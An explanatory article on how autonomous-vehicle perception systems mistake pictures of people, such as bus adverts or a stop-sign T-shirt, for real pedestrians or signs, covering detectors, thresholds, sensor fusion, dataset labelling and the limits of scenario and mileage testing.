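# Testing autonomous-vehicle perception for edge cases such as painted-on pedestrians

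## How a driving system detects people, and what counts as an edge case

A self-driving car can brake for a picture of a person, such as one in an advertisement on the side of a bus. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* reports that John McDermid, a computer scientist at the University of York who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles, has described one such emergency stop, for the life-size actors on a film advert. He did not name the company or give the date.

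The error arises in the perception system, the part of a driving system that turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a motion. Testing it means finding out how often that list is wrong, and in which situations, before a wrong or missing entry hurts somebody. This is hard because the software's rules for telling a person from a shrub come from training on example images rather than from engineers, and no set of examples covers every street.

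### From a camera frame to the brakes

A car is following a bus through a city. A frame from its forward camera is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The frame goes into a detector, a trained neural network that marks objects in sensor data. For each region that might hold an object, the detector outputs a box, a type such as "pedestrian" or "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks the candidates. A pedestrian score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that a person is there only if the developers have calibrated the scores on data that resemble the scene.

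Detectors usually produce far more candidates than there are objects, so the software drops every candidate whose score falls below a set threshold. The rest go to a tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. If a pedestrian box overlaps the position predicted for a pedestrian from the previous frame, the tracker treats the two as one object and estimates its speed and direction. Many trackers accept an object only after several detections in a row. This filters out brief flickers but adds a delay. At 10 frames a second, waiting for a third detection instead of acting on the first takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 metres. A prediction module then projects each tracked object's path a few seconds ahead, and a planner compares it with the car's intended path and brakes if the two cross too soon.

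The planner uses the list of detected objects, not the camera image. If a printed picture of a person is wrongly listed as a pedestrian, a hard stop can be the correct response to that list.

The detector learns from labelled images. Human annotators draw boxes around the people, cars and bicycles in a large set of recorded frames and give each box a type. During training, the network predicts boxes and types for a frame, a formula called the loss measures how far these are from the annotators', and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. After many passes over the data, the network gives high pedestrian scores to pixel patterns like those annotators marked as pedestrians. Research datasets for this work vary widely in size. *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025) lists about 15,000 frames and 8 object classes for the KITTI dataset, and over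 a million frames and 23 classes for nuScenes.

This procedure does not teach the detector that people are solid and alive. A sharp life-size photograph of an actor has nearly the same pixels as the actor. Training does little to make the detector distinguish the two unless the training set includes enough such photographs that annotators deliberately did not mark as pedestrians. Researchers who studied video recordings of self-driving cars said in Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), "Every human-shaped blob on the video stream is considered a pedestrian". That is probably too strong, since a detector can learn to discount some posters. But the pedestrian category leaves out most of what a human driver would use, such as whether someone is marching in a demonstration or running after a bus.

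Some newer systems replace much of this chain with an end-to-end model, a single network that maps sensor data directly to a driving path or steering and braking. Such a network need not contain an equivalent of the entry "pedestrian, 0.88", so a tester may be unable to tell whether the car braked for the poster or for the bus's brake lights. Some designs do keep an object list as a side output. Experts disagree about whether end-to-end models cope better with unfamiliar scenes. Jeremy Carlson, who leads research on autonomous driving at S&P Global Mobility, told Tech Brew that they equip the vehicle with more reasoning. Phil Koopman, an engineer with some 30 years in self-driving safety, is less hopeful. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), he suspects end-to-end training is the cause when retraining fails to remove a bad behaviour. He labels this as speculation, and neither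 he nor Carlson gives measurements.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that arrives from each direction. Cameras are cheap and capture enough detail to recognise objects, signs and lane markings, though *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes that they do poorly at night and in direct sun glare. An image does not record distance, so camera-only systems have to infer it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, describes how these systems extract features from several cameras' images and project them onto a ground plane. A man 1.8 metres tall and a full-size print of him, both 20 metres away, fill roughly the same pixels.

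Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, to a surface 30 metres away and back. The echoes form a cloud of 3D points with precise geometry, but the points are sparse and unevenly spread. The sensors are also expensive, and heavy rain or fog degrades them. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. It keeps working in rain, fog and snow, but its points are even sparser and trace outlines badly, so it is poor at telling a person from a post.

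Lidar is nearly enough to rule out a pedestrian painted on the road, because the laser detects only road where the person should stand. A pedestrian printed on the side of a bus is harder to rule out, because lidar and radar both detect something solid where the camera detector reports a person. Lidar can still distinguish the two by shape, since the side of the bus is flat and a man standing in front of it would add a patch of points half a metre or so nearer than the panel behind him. This helps only if enough points land on the spot and the software uses the difference.

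Sensor fusion combines camera, radar and lidar data into one estimate of the scene. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) sorts fusion methods by the stage at which they combine the data. Low-level fusion joins raw data, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image before a network extracts any features. Mid-level fusion joins the features that networks have extracted from each sensor's data. High-level fusion merges the decisions that each sensor's software has made separately, which works well when a sensor is missing, but the decisions can conflict. Suppose a bus has a picture of an actor printed on its side, and the camera software reports a pedestrian while the lidar software reports only a bus. If the car brakes whenever either one reports a person, it will brake for the picture. Requiring both to agree would prevent this, but may also cause the car to miss a real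 pedestrian who returns only a few lidar points through fog.

*Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a more elaborate scheme, HydraFusion, which switches between early, middle and late fusion according to the driving scene. The paper points out that HydraFusion then depends on reading the scene accurately. This is a drawback when the system meets something unfamiliar. A second sensor does not guarantee robustness either. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five camera-radar designs under eight kinds of disturbance to the image and three to the radar data. Even moderate image disturbances caused severe losses, which the study links to the designs' reliance on the camera. The disturbances did not include bus adverts, so the result is only indirect evidence here, but it shows that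 camera errors can get through fusion.

### The threshold and its two kinds of error

A false positive is a detection of something that is not there, such as a printed person reported as a pedestrian. A false negative is a real object that the system fails to report. The threshold trades one against the other. Suppose that the detector returns four candidate pedestrians in the frame behind the bus, with these invented scores:

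| Candidate | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult at the kerb | 0.93 | kept | kept | kept |
| Actor printed on the bus | 0.88 | false positive | false positive | dropped |
| Child half hidden behind a parked car | 0.41 | kept | false negative | false negative |
| Shrub | 0.34 | false positive | dropped | dropped |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 means the system detects the child, but it also mistakes the shrub for a person. No threshold can exclude the printed actor without also excluding the child, because the print scores higher than the child does. Either the detector has to score the print lower, or another part of the system has to override the detection.

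A low error rate per frame still produces many errors over hours of driving. At 10 frames a second, one false pedestrian per 100,000 frames is one every 10,000 seconds, or about every 2.8 hours. A hundred cars that each drive ten hours a day would together produce about 360 a day. Most of these need not lead to braking, because the tracker discards single-frame errors. If errors in successive frames were independent, three in a row would occur about once in three million years of driving.

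Errors in successive frames are not independent. The actor pictured on the bus is still there in the next frame, and a car that follows the bus for 20 seconds can collect 200 frames of the same error. The tracker then passes on what looks like a steadily detected pedestrian. The average error rate per frame is therefore a poor guide to how often a car will brake. At 10 frames per second, one error in 100,000 frames could mean a single harmless false detection every 2.8 hours, or an unbroken run of 200 false detections about every 560 hours.

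Failing to brake for a person can be fatal. In March 2018, a self-driving car struck and killed a woman in Arizona (University of York, *Expert Reaction*, 2018). False positives are considered less serious. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, associates them with lost comfort and disturbed traffic flow, and associates false negatives with safety-critical failures.

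Records of phantom braking, or braking for an obstacle that does not exist or does not matter, suggest that this is too mild. They come mostly from driver-assistance systems in ordinary vehicles. In May 2026 Hyundai reported to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that the front-camera software in certain models could apply the brakes earlier than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* attributes this defect to "conservatively tuned" logic and warns of rear-end crashes. The recall covers more than 421,000 vehicles, and *Hyundai Santa Cruz and Tucson Recall* (2026) counts 376 reports, including four rear-end crashes with four alleged injuries. Hyundai does not describe the tuned quantity as a confidence threshold, but the trade-off is similar, because tuning the system to brake earlier also leads to unwanted braking. According to Carrier Management (2024), an older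 and larger investigation covered about 3 million Hondas, and by April 2024 NHTSA had received reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related to unexpected braking in them.

Heavy trucks have a worse record of false braking. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* recounts a 2023 investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks in which the reports of false activation included 24 crashes and one death. The Paccar recall happened because the software lost the radar's mounting position and registered objects in the next lane as if they were in the truck's path, a fault unrelated to thresholds. These counts show that a developer cannot treat an unnecessary stop as harmless, but not that the brakes were tuned wrongly on balance, because they don't include the number of collisions that the same settings prevented.

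### Rare on the road, or rare in the data

Developers narrow the problem by declaring an operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend the system to drive itself. A robotaxi company might choose the mapped streets of one city, below 60 km/h, without snow. The car then does not need to be able to drive in snow, but it must be able to detect when snow has begun. The company cannot exclude pictures of people, such as those on bus adverts, in the same way, because they appear on too many city streets.

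An input is "out-of-distribution" if it differs statistically from the data on which the model was trained, whether or not the developer intended the system to handle it. Koopman illustrates this with a chart on which the training data form two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A road still damp after rain lies between the clusters, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both clusters, and the model has no basis for responding to it.

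The printed actor is hard to place on this chart. The pixels inside his bounding box put him well within the pedestrian cluster, which is why he scores 0.88. But he is flat, a window frame may cut him off at the knee, and he moves down the street with his legs still, all of which are unusual for a pedestrian. Whether he is out-of-distribution depends on which of these features one measures.

"Edge case" is defined even more loosely. In much of the industry it means something rare on the road. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. The same article reports that robotaxis' trouble with school buses does not count, because school buses are relatively common. Rahmani and colleagues' survey quotes an earlier definition by Koopman and co-authors, which also describes "a rare situation",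 but one that a full-scale fleet would meet often enough for it to be a problem. The survey adopts a revised version that includes new things, such as e-scooters when they first appeared, as well as rare ones.

Koopman's 2026 definition of an edge case covers anything "under-represented (or entirely missing) in the training data" and no longer requires it to be rare on the road. School buses qualify if the training set has too few of them, and so do people in shorts if the data was recorded in winter. His team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. The system produced false negatives for road workers and people in raincoats, whom drivers encounter regularly.

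The definition also covers new combinations of ordinary things. Any good training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour when they appear together can depend on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. If a person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Koopman also asks what a car would do about a student wearing a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. Here the sign is a picture on a real person, whereas in the bus advert the person is part of the picture. Some authors reserve "corner case" for such combinations and "edge case" for a single condition at its extreme, but Rahmani and colleagues note that the literature often uses the two interchangeably.

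Defining the term this way has drawbacks. Koopman holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an autonomous vehicle is by definition an encounter with an edge case. Taken literally, this means the label can be applied only after a failure, and it attributes to training data some errors that may come from a badly chosen threshold or a poor fusion rule. The older usage is worse, though, because it lets a company excuse a failure as rare when the situation was common and only the data were thin. Koopman describes edge cases as a heavy tail, with so many kinds of rare event that together they carry much of the risk. Companies already rely on remote assistants, people whom the car can contact for help, to deal with some of these events.

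Under the newer definition, people who write test plans need to know what is in a car's training set. Traffic counts can show how many buses carry life-size adverts, but not whether those buses are an edge case for a particular car. Outside testers rarely get to search the training set, and even the developer can search it only for combinations that somebody has already thought of.

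## Pictures taken for people: reported cases and their causes

Four reports of driving software mistaking a picture for the real thing have reached the press, and their quality varies widely. One is based on a few sentences a professor said to journalists. Another comes from a man in Arizona who repeatedly filmed the same trick.

### The four cases

John McDermid's story of an emergency stop triggered by a bus advert is the least documented case. The advert was for *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, a spy film, and he is quoted as saying that "to an AI, it was human beings". Guessing Headlights reports that he told the story at a press briefing in early 2026, but takes his words from the Daily Mail, which had them from the Daily Telegraph. The briefing gave journalists background on the technology before the robotaxi company Waymo started a pilot in London. According to Science Media Centre's *Driverless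 taxis coming to London*, McDermid was one of the four speakers, but the centre's summary of the briefing does not mention a bus.

The film came out in 2015. Studios advertise a film around its release, so the stop probably happened that year or soon after. If so, the software is more than ten years old, and the stop predates the name Waymo, which Google's project took in December 2016. Guessing Headlights names Waymo in its headline but concedes further down that McDermid never named the company. It attributes the stop to strong pressure from regulators over school buses in 2025, which it says made Waymo's cars too cautious around all buses. That pressure cannot have caused a stop in or around 2015.

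The story gained details as other outlets repeated it. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster that took it from the Express, sets it on a London street. DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians*, which summarises the Telegraph, gives no location. None of these accounts makes clear whether McDermid was in the car, saw a recording or heard about the stop from a developer.

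In 2017, researchers at Cognata, a firm that builds driving simulators, found that image-recognition software had marked cyclists pictured on the back of a van as real. The data came from an ordinary camera. MIT Technology Review published the image in *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded*, which does not name the software or report that any car braked. Cognata had a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells simulators that let carmakers test for such errors.

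A car behind that van might not have braked at all. The pictured cyclists move at the van's speed, so a tracker would register cyclists at a steady distance ahead, and a planner would not need to stop for them until the van slowed down. A pedestrian pictured on a bus in the next lane is a bigger problem, because prediction software has to allow for a pedestrian stepping into the car's path.

In September 2020, a Tesla in Sydney seems to have mistaken a picture of Ben Fordham, a breakfast radio host, for a pedestrian. The picture was part of an advertisement for his show on a city bus. According to a tweet cited in EFTM's *Ben Fordham can stop Tesla traffic all over town* (2020), the car took him for someone about to step out from behind the bus, and kept stopping. It was running Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance function, which steers, brakes and accelerates. David Jones, an electronics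 engineer who runs the YouTube channel EEVblog, posted a video of the problem on 27 September.

The press exaggerated the incident. B&T's *Tesla Autopilot Amusingly Confuses Ben Fordham's Bus Poster Ad As Real Pedestrian* describes "Tesla cars", in the plural, as being in disarray, but the only evidence it cites is Jones's video. It also places the advert on the back of the buses, whereas Automotive World's *The limits of computer vision are coming into sharp focus* places it on the side and describes the car as Jones's own. The position matters for anyone trying to reproduce the error, because a car faces a rear panel squarely for as long as it follows the bus in the same lane, while a side panel is visible mostly from the next lane or at a junction. EFTM mistakenly blames Tesla's "facial recognition feature", but pedestrian detection does not involve identifying whose face it is.

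The T-shirt is the best-tested of the four. In 2024 Jason Carr, who makes videos about electric bikes in Arizona, had a stop sign printed on a shirt and displayed it in front of Waymo's driverless Jaguar I-Paces. In his first video, a car stopped when he came out from behind parked cars. Commenters objected that it had stopped for a man walking into traffic, so he repeated the test from the pavement. CarExpert, an Australian motoring site, reports that the cars stopped in three of four further attempts, and that a stopped car drove on once he walked away or hid the shirt. Carscoops reports that the cars stopped less consistently at night, perhaps because cotton reflects headlights less well than a road sign does.

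Hiding the shirt is close to a proper control, because the man and the place stay the same and only the sign disappears. But with only four attempts, three stops are compatible with a true stopping rate anywhere between about 20 and 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and Carr chose which clips to post. Waymo did not immediately reply to Carscoops. *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, classes the case as a hazard because nobody was harmed.

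| Case | Who vouches for it | Recording | Vehicle | Year | Worth as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors on a bus | McDermid, through newspapers | none cited | not named | probably about 2015 | an anecdote |
| Cyclists on a van | Cognata | one published image | none, only camera software | 2017 | good for the detection error, none for braking |
| Radio host on a bus | Jones, and a tweet | one video | a Tesla, model not given | 2020 | fair for one car |
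| Stop sign on a T-shirt | Carr | several videos | Waymo Jaguar I-Pace | 2024 | fairly good, few trials |

Even a good road video shows only that the car stopped. The object detection that made it stop is recorded in the car's log, which the developer keeps. The Sydney car, for example, might have stopped because a bus was braking or pulling out, not because it mistook a picture for a person.

### How a picture passes for a person

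Each pixel of a camera image records the light that arrived along one line, but not how far that light travelled. In a simple camera, an object's image height in pixels is h = f × H / Z, where H is the object's real height, Z is its distance and f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,500, a man 1.8 metres tall standing 20 metres away is 135 pixels high. A full-size print of him at 20 metres is also 135 pixels high. So is a half-size print at 10 metres, because halving both H and Z leaves H / Z unchanged.

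Software that runs the formula backwards, to get distance from image height, has to assume a real height. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) assumes 1.7 metres for everyone in one of its analyses of pedestrian detection. This works tolerably for real adults. But a 3.4-metre figure on a billboard 40 metres away is as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre person at 20 metres, so the software would calculate half the true distance and the car would seem to have half the room to stop. The Autopian's *SUV With Emergency Braking Mistakes Billboard Ad For Real Car* reports that the emergency braking of a Li Auto L9, a large Chinese SUV, reacted to a vehicle in a billboard advertisement. A wrong distance estimate may have contributed, but that is only a guess.

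Software can also estimate a pedestrian's distance from the point where the feet meet the road. On a level road, the further away the feet are, the closer they are to the horizon in the image. If the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and the printed man's shoes are 0.8 metres up the side of the bus, 20 metres ahead, the shoes appear 1,500 × 0.7 / 20, or about 52 pixels, below the horizon. Software that assumes the shoes are on the ground computes a distance of 1,500 × 1.5 / 52, or about 43 metres, whereas the estimate from his height is 20 metres.

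A developer could flag detections that show that contradiction, but this would also flag real people standing above the road. Newsflare's *Tesla 'bug' causes car to brake* describes dashcam footage from Bangkok in which a Tesla slowed sharply as a *songthaew*, a pick-up truck used as a shared taxi, drove past with passengers standing on the back. The driver thought automatic emergency braking had activated, although he said he was driving manually. He considered it a glitch, and the braking may have been unnecessary, but the detection was correct because the people were there and could have fallen off. The footage also gives a reason not to discard every pedestrian whose bounding box lies inside a vehicle's.

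Apart from the geometry, a detector mistakes a picture for a person because of the picture's outline and colours. Advertisers photograph actors in good light and from the front, and the print reproduces their skin and clothes accurately, so the picture gives a detector much more visual evidence of a person than many pedestrians on a real street do.

A picture that shows only part of a person can still be mistaken for a real one. Fordham's advert showed his face, and the car reportedly took him for someone emerging from behind the bus. That mistake is understandable, since parked cars often hide the lower half of people on the street. Braun and colleagues had their annotators estimate the full extent of every partly hidden person and draw the box around all of it. They trained some of their detectors on people who were up to 80 per cent hidden. On a test of heavily hidden pedestrians, these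 missed about 34 per cent, compared with about 52 per cent for the version trained only on mostly visible people. That improvement is worth keeping, but a detector that can infer a whole body from a head and one shoulder can presumably do the same with a poster. Tesla's training data are not public, so this is only a plausible explanation for the Sydney case.

A human driver uses cues in the image without noticing them, such as the actor's motionless legs, the border of the picture and the lettering across his chest. A neural network that sees several frames or a wide enough part of the scene can learn any of these cues, but only if training penalizes it for ignoring them. None of them is safe as a fixed rule. For example, people waiting at a crossing also keep their legs still, and the reflection of a passer-by in a shop window has moving legs.

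The detector also usually lacks a more suitable category for the picture, since the categories that Stockholm University lists for driving systems include cars, bicyclists, pedestrians and trucks.

### Whether lidar settles the matter

MIT Technology Review concluded from the van that most autonomous cars overcome such images by combining several types of sensor. This is right for a pedestrian painted or projected on the road, but not always for one printed on a bus. If the software checks only for something solid at that place, it will find the side of the bus and treat the printed pedestrian as confirmed. Radar, which the magazine lists among Autopilot's sensors, would also detect a solid object there, because a bus is large and metal and returns a strong echo.

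Checking the shape is more useful. For example, if a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, its points at 20 metres are about 7 centimetres apart across and 14 centimetres apart down, so roughly 90 of them land on an area the size of a standing adult. At 60 metres, only about 10 do. A car at 50 km/h that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop, and at that distance about 36 points land on the area. A man in front of the bus would move most of those points towards the car by at least the thickness of his body. With range errors of a few centimetres, software should usually be able to distinguish him from a flat panel before the car has to brake.

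A car with lidar often has the depth data it needs to reject the printed actor. If it still brakes for him, its fusion rule probably does not use that data. A test based on the same data would classify the passengers on the back of the Bangkok taxi as real, because they have depth.

Statues and shop mannequins have depth too, so a mannequin left on the pavement passes every test of shape. If it wears a coat, it also passes most tests of colour. Danny Atsmon, the chief executive of Cognata, told MIT Technology Review that glass is invisible to lidar, that radar mostly picks up metal, and that pictures can fool a camera. He slightly overstates the point about glass, which does return some laser light at some angles. But a poster behind the glass of a bus shelter or a reflection in a shop window can still give the lidar a confusing set of points where the camera detects a person.

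The T-shirt is a harder problem for lidar. Waymo's cars carry lidar, as EFTM mentions when it contrasts them with Teslas, and they stopped anyway. A real stop sign is also a flat panel, so lidar cannot use flatness to rule out a printed one. Colour and lettering identify a stop sign, and only the camera reads those well. Atsmon similarly notes that lidar cannot tell a red traffic light from a green one. In Carr's case, lidar could at most have established that the sign was on a man's chest. Carr thinks the car took him for a construction worker holding a sign, and Carscoops finds that reasonable. If so, the car misjudged what the sign meant in that position, a problem that Koopman anticipates with the example of a student in the same sort of shirt.

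### What the training labels teach

Whether a detector learns to reject posters depends a good deal on how annotators are told to handle them. There are three possible policies.

Annotators can leave a poster of a person without a box, so that it counts as background like a wall or a tree. They can draw a box and give it its own label, such as "depiction". Or they can mark it as an "ignore" region, which the software disregards. CityPersons, a widely used pedestrian dataset with 5,000 images from 27 cities, marks posters, statues and reflections as ignore regions, and so does WiderPerson, a dataset of crowded scenes.

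Braun and colleagues count a pedestrian as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the annotator's box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. A detection that matches no pedestrian is a false positive, unless more than half of it lies inside an ignore region. In that case, the scoring software discards it without counting it for or against the detector.

Suppose 100 test images contain 200 pedestrians and 10 life-size posters. Detector A reports every poster as a person. Detector B has learned to ignore posters, but as a result it misses two more pedestrians than Detector A does.

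| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found | 180 of 200 | 178 of 200 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 11% |
| False detections on shrubs, bins and so on | 5 | 5 |
| Detections on posters | 10 | 0 |
| False positives per image if posters are "ignore" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| False positives per image if posters count | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Under the ignore rule, A is the better detector because it has the same number of false positives as B and a lower miss rate, so a researcher who picks models by this score will reject B. If detections on posters count as false positives, A has three times as many as B. Reducing them to B's level would require raising A's threshold, which would make it miss more real pedestrians.

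Ignore regions have a similar effect in training. Besides the labelled people, the training software picks boxes from the background of each image, and the loss goes up when the network gives one of them a high pedestrian score. This is how a detector learns that a hedge is not a person. The software usually doesn't pick background boxes from ignore regions, so the loss is the same whether the network gives the printed actor a score of 0.05 or 0.95, and training doesn't correct the higher score. A detector learns more about the poster from a dataset whose annotators never noticed it than from one whose annotators marked it as "ignore", because an unmarked poster counts as background and a detection there can raise the loss.

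Researchers still have a good reason to use ignore regions, which also cover groups too dense to separate into individuals and people too small for an accurate box. Treating those areas as background would train the network to overlook people. When Braun and colleagues turned off ignore handling, the average miss rate rose from 9.4 to 10.9 per cent for clearly visible pedestrians and from 22.8 to 24.5 per cent for small ones. They averaged the miss rate over nine threshold settings, ranging from one false positive per hundred images to one per image. The exemption is worth having for crowds. Whether to extend it to posters is a separate decision, but the data format makes it easy to make both decisions at once.

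The EuroCity Persons dataset labels depictions of people separately from real people. Braun and colleagues, at Daimler and the Delft University of Technology, drove a camera through 31 cities in 12 European countries and had annotators mark more than 238,200 people in some 47,300 images. Depictions, such as large posters, and reflections, such as those in shop windows, share their own object class. Real people behind glass have a different tag, and the scoring software treats them as ignore regions. A detector is therefore not penalized for reporting or missing passengers behind a bus's windows, but reporting an actor pictured on the side of the bus counts as a false positive. The paper calls its policy on depictions strict and justifies it by the application. Because the depictions are labeled, anyone who prefers a more lenient rule can apply one.

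Because the posters are recorded in the data, the researchers could also count how often detectors mistook them for pedestrians. They took the version of their best detector that had been trained on pedestrians of all sizes and sorted its false positives by cause at many thresholds. Clothes, depictions and reflections were main sources of error. As the threshold rose, false positives became fewer and the share due to depictions and reflections grew. The detector must have reported fewer posters too, but other errors fell faster.

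This finding is more directly relevant to braking than the overall error rates are. According to the paper, driver-assistance systems can get by with detecting about 90 per cent of people as long as false alarms are close to zero. Such systems run at a high detection threshold, where depictions make up the largest share of the remaining false alarms.

The size of that part is less certain than the trend. At the strictest setting in the analysis, the detector produced one false positive per 250 images, or roughly 48 in the daytime test set of about 12,000 images (30 per cent of 40,219). About 40 per cent of the false positives were boxes that touched a real person but fitted badly or duplicated another box. The remaining 60 per cent includes depictions and reflections along with every other kind of background. The camera sampled one frame every four seconds, so a single poster next to a queue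 at a traffic light could account for several false positives. The detectors also date from 2018, and newer ones may perform differently.

A detector may not learn from posters even if they count as background, because an image contains far more background boxes than training can use, and a random selection will mostly consist of road, sky and walls. Some training methods therefore search for the boxes on which the network is most wrong, a technique called hard example mining. This search will find a poster with a pedestrian score of 0.88, but also a real pedestrian whom the annotators missed. Mining teaches a network about posters quickly, but unless the labels are nearly complete, it also teaches the network to overlook people. When Braun and colleagues deleted a quarter of the person labels from the training set, the average miss rate of one detector rose from 12.2 to 13.9 per cent without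 mining, and from 12.1 to 15.1 per cent with it.

The opposite mistake, labelling a picture as a person, seems to do more harm than its frequency suggests. The same researchers added false pedestrian boxes to the training data. Randomly placed boxes equal to 20 per cent of the number of real ones changed nothing. The researchers then ran a half-trained detector over the training images and labelled its 11,000 most confident false positives as pedestrians. These equalled only 10 per cent of the number of real boxes, but the average miss rate rose from 9.4 to 12.7 per cent. Random boxes mostly contain pavement and wall, which have nothing in common for a network to learn. The confident false positives look like people, and many may well have been posters and reflections, since depictions are common among such errors. The experiment did not separate these out, so it is unknown how much of the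 damage came from pictures.

EuroCity Persons limited its annotators to 1 per cent of boxes around people who do not exist, and a second team checked the work. With 238,200 people in the dataset, that limit would still allow more than 2,000 such boxes. Carmakers and robotaxi companies rarely publish their labelling rules, so nobody outside Tesla or Waymo can tell whether annotators labelled posters as background, ignore regions or people in the data used to develop the cars that Jones and Carr filmed.

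## Why the cases cannot all be listed

A developer can label pictures like the printed actor as depictions, retrain the detector and add a bus with a film advert to its test plan, but only after someone notices the problem. Fairly simple arithmetic shows that nobody can list and test every case of this kind in advance, though doing so would be safer.

### Combinations of ordinary things

Suppose a tester describes street scenes with 20 factors, such as the weather, the time of day, the shape of the road and the type of vehicle in the next lane, and gives each factor five possible values. That makes 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, different scenes. A simulator that ran one scene per second would need three million years to run them all. Adding a 21st factor, for whatever is printed on the vehicle in the next lane, would raise this to 15 million years.

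Testers therefore settle for covering every combination of a few factors at a time, a technique called combinatorial testing. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) still calls it a cornerstone of test design for driving systems. In its simplest form, every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Twenty factors with five values each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, or 4,750 in total. A single test scene covers 190 of these, so at least 25 tests are needed, and a few dozen are enough in practice.

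*ComOpT* (2021), which describes a tool for testing driving systems, gives an example with three factors. If the first scene is a car driving straight ahead on a straight road in sunshine, the tool proposes a second scene with a U-turn at a T-junction in rain. The two scenes have no values in common, so the second adds three new pairs of values, the most that one scene can add.

Covering every combination of three factors takes at least 125 tests, and every combination of four takes at least 625. The number keeps growing, and covering every combination of all 20 factors requires the full list. Finding the smallest set of tests is also computationally hard, according to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), so tools search for a reasonably small one.

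The argument for testing only small combinations of conditions is that most bugs need only a few conditions to coincide. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90 per cent of software failures. This figure probably does not carry over to a neural network, whose pedestrian score depends on thousands of pixels at once. The paper recommends testing small combinations for neural-network detectors, but it warns that a fault may need more factors than the tests combine, and says that testers usually add random tests for this reason.

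The car might make an emergency stop for the printed actor only if five conditions are all met, for example a bus in the next lane, a life-size figure on its side, good light, a short distance and a planned path close to the bus. If each condition is one of five possible values, one combination in 3,125 has all five. A set of 50 tests that covers every pair of values but is otherwise random would have about a 1.6 per cent chance of including that combination. The tests could therefore include every pair of these conditions without the car ever braking.

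A missing factor is a worse problem, because no number of tests will help. If the tester's list has no entry for pictures on vehicles, the simulator will draw every bus in plain paint, and none of the 9.5 × 10^13 scenes will contain a printed actor. Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, point out that the industry's guidance on such hazards lists scenario factors without claiming to be exhaustive, and gives no concrete method for finding new ones. Their own method uses statistical tests to pick out scenes that a model of the known conditions explains poorly, and experts then look for the cause. This method can find a missing factor, but only after a car has recorded it.

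Software can also find the categories in recorded traffic. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, train a neural network to sort highway recordings into groups, because a list of tags written by experts cannot reveal a scenario that falls outside the tags. This method does not need an expert's list of scenarios, but somebody still has to choose what to measure. The network receives only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so it cannot distinguish a bus carrying a film advert from a plain bus in the same place.

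*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) distinguishes coverage from completeness and warns that a collection of scenarios can score well on coverage while omitting relevant aspects of the driving data. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) similarly criticizes test tracks and simulation because each "only tests things you have thought of".

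### How many miles would be enough

Testing on public roads does not require a list of cases, because bus adverts turn up whether or not anyone has thought of them. Testers still have to work out how far a car must drive before they can conclude much from an absence of failures.

If every mile carries the same chance p of a failure, independent of the other miles, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that a car's failure rate is below p, a tester needs the car to drive n miles without a failure, where n is large enough that a car with rate p would do so only 5 per cent of the time. This means (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n ≈ 3/p.

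In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on US roads. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates that autonomous cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without causing a death to show that their rate is no higher. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If one death occurred along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

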